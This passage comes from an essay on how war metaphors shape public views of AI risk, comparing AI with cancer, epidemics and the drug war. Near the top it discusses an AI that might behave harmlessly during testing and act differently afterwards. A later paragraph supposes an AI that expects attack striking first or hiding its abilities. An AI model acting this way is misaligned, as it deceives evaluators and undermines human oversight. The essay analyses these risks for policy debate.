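| Has aims? | No | Drugs do not; smugglers and dealers do | No | Yes in Goldstein's scenario; Narayanan and Kapoor see faults in a tool |
| Reacts to defences? | Tumours evolve resistance, without foresight | Traffickers change routes and products | New variants evolve, without foresight | Might foresee a defence and act before it is ready |
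| Responds to threats or bargains? | No | People in the trade do | No | Possibly, if its power is close to humanity's |
| Allows a final victory? | For some patients, not for cancer as a whole | Unlikely while people want to buy | Rarely, as with smallpox | Shutting down one system would not stop someone from building another |

The second row is the most important. Tumours and viruses change in response to treatment only because the cells or variants that happen to survive multiply. A virus cannot behave harmlessly during a vaccine trial and then spread once the trial is over, but an AI that could plan might do something similar. Both camps therefore take deception seriously, though they disagree about how hard it is to catch.

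The drug trade is the older case closest to AI risk, because the people who run it adapt. Nixon's officials measured progress by counting arrests. A company that counted the misbehaving AI systems it caught could repeat their mistake, because the clumsiest systems, like the smallest dealers, would be the easiest to catch.

War talk about AI could also affect the AI systems themselves, because they learn from text that people write, and a system able to plan could take account of threats against it. On Goldstein's model, an AI that expects humans to attack has a reason to strike first or to hide what it can do. He also draws on research into ethnic conflict, in which a group turns violent when it comes to fear for its status or survival, and warns against a culture that treats AIs as unworthy of moral consideration. The idea that hostile language could help bring about a conflict with AI is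 only a conjecture, but the older wars on diseases could not have revealed this risk, because a tumour is not affected by what people say about it.

### Asking for restraint

Describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit risky habits. This is the finding most likely to worry anyone who wants AI development to stop, because not building something is also a way of limiting oneself. If restraint does not feel like fighting, people who are told they are in a fight with AI may prefer a more active response, such as building stronger AI to defend themselves.

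That is an inference, and it applies better to some people than to others. The cancer experiments were about people changing their own habits. A citizen who supports a halt to superintelligence gives up very little, because the restraint falls on a few companies. The parallel is closer for those companies and their governments. A government that believes it is in a fight has reason to want the most powerful systems for itself, and it can make a respectable argument for building them by citing Narayanan and Kapoor's point that defenders need capable AI too.

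Campaigners could try to avoid the problem by presenting restraint as part of the fight, as the article about a war against climate change did with saving energy. Advocates of a halt could explain that the only way to win is not to create the opponent. But in the cancer experiments, such explanations worked no better than plain wording, so this one might only undo harm caused by the metaphor.

Amodei's image of pacing has a different weakness. "Pace" comes from running, and readers found a race against climate change less urgent than a war. Perhaps pacing makes restraint sound sensible but the danger mild. To test both guesses, researchers could describe the same limit on training more powerful systems as part of a fight, as pacing, or in equally serious plain language, then ask readers to choose between the limit and a programme to build defensive AI. If the lesson from cancer carries over,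 readers of the fight version should be the most likely to choose the defensive programme.

### Leaving it to the government

People tend to associate "war" with government measures, which was a drawback during the pandemic, when leaders needed individuals to act. It would matter much less for AI, because ordinary people have no protective step comparable to wearing a mask. Governments are the obvious ones to limit training, inspect companies and negotiate with other countries, so if war language does make people look to the state, it may help campaigners for regulation. This is also an inference from word associations, since the pandemic experiments found little sign that war wording made people feel less responsible.

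Describing AI risk as a fight could lead to the concentration of power that critics of emergency powers feared. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defence against superintelligence requires humanity "to unite against a common enemy, so to speak", with central control over the technology. They think this would make other dangers worse. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, to undermine democracy or to profit at others' expense, and they want to prevent the concentration of power, which often means making strong AI more widely available. A policy suited to fighting a superintelligence could therefore be wrong if no such enemy exists.

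The earlier cases give their worry some support. The American war on drugs left behind agencies, laws and police equipment that outlasted officials' use of the phrase. Governments that gained control of AI in the name of a fight might likewise be slow to return it. But Hungary's emergency powers had causes other than pandemic rhetoric, and government control of AI probably would too, since a government could want it for AI's military uses regardless of the metaphor.

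Companies might also benefit from such a shift. If AI is an enemy that the state must fight, a developer can present itself as a supplier of weapons to the defenders, even though it created the danger. The word "misaligned" at least keeps attention on the fact that someone made the product badly.

### Developers, users and rivals

The war on drugs came to treat people as the enemy, and that lesson seems the most likely to apply to AI. An AI system, like heroin, can't be arrested, but the people around it are easy to name. The headline about a war against AI introduces a summary about companies, and a suicide bomb has a human builder. The prediction that hostility would spread from AI systems to their makers is inferred from one campaign in one country, but the first step is already visible in how people write about AI.

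Hostility towards AI companies can be reasonable, because developers can change what they are doing, as could the officials and drug companies that ACT UP opposed. "Fight" then means what it does in any political campaign. The word misleads when it presents the staff of AI companies as attackers. By definition, nobody intended what a misaligned system does, so its makers may be reckless or negligent, but they are not attacking anyone. The distinction matters most when someone takes the word "war" literally enough to think that violence against the staff would be self-defence.

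AI users are less likely to be treated as the enemy, since hundreds of millions of people use AI for homework and e-mail. The exception would be people who seem to side with the machines. Goldstein, for example, proposes property rights for AIs in order to prevent a war, and people who thought the war had begun might see anyone who proposed this as a traitor.

Talk of a fight with AI could turn into talk of a fight with China or the United States. A rival country could become the enemy even more easily than China did when Trump spoke of a "Chinese virus", because AI systems do come from particular countries, whose armies already compete. If many people already connect AI with a rival country, that could explain why perceived AI risk is associated with support for military AI. In that case, warnings about AI as an enemy could speed up the race that the people giving them want to stop.

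Goldstein raises the opposite possibility, that leaders might turn against AI to avoid blame. If AI takes many people's jobs, a government could declare the machines the enemy to draw attention away from the policies that left those people without work. Similarly, some historians think Argentina's rulers used the Falklands war in 1982 to distract from trouble at home.

### Party and hawkishness

The experiments on crime, COVID-19 and climate change had conflicting results on how political party affects people's responses to metaphors, so they give no simple rule to apply to AI. Panzeri and colleagues guessed, after seeing the results, that people accept a metaphor's implications when these fit what they already believe, and applying that idea to AI is a further guess.

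If it holds, people's attitude to military force may be a better trait to look at than their political party. In the nine-country survey, people who accepted military force more readily also supported military AI more, by 0.17 points for each point on the scale. This link was stronger than the one for perceived risk. War language about AI might therefore divide hawks, who could hear a call to arm, from doves, who could hear a reason to distrust the speaker. A campaigner who tested only a message's average effect could miss this, because the two reactions might cancel out.

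Party affiliation could still come to shape opinions about AI risk. War language barely changed people's views on lockdowns, likely in part because those views were already fixed. Opinions about AI risk may be easier to influence while they are new, so any metaphor, good or bad, could have more effect now than after the parties have taken fixed positions.

### Alarm with nothing to do

War language was better at making climate change seem urgent than at getting people to act. The sunscreen experiments suggest this is partly because describing a threat as an enemy can make an ordinary remedy look inadequate.

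By inference, this should be a serious problem for fight language about AI, because in the best-known version the AI cannot lose. "The contest wouldn't even be close" implies that no defence would be adequate, and gives readers no reason to support research on defences. It might also encourage fatalism, as battle language about cancer may have done slightly, even though the patient could win that battle.

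Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the outcome is fixed only if someone builds the machine. Their title is a conditional, and their remedy is a halt before any fight begins. But "We'd Lose" is easier to remember than its condition. A reader who believes that some country will build superintelligence anyway, and that people would lose to it, has no obvious reason to write to a legislator. That reader would need to know what a halt involves and why rival countries might keep to one, and the image of a fight does not help with either.
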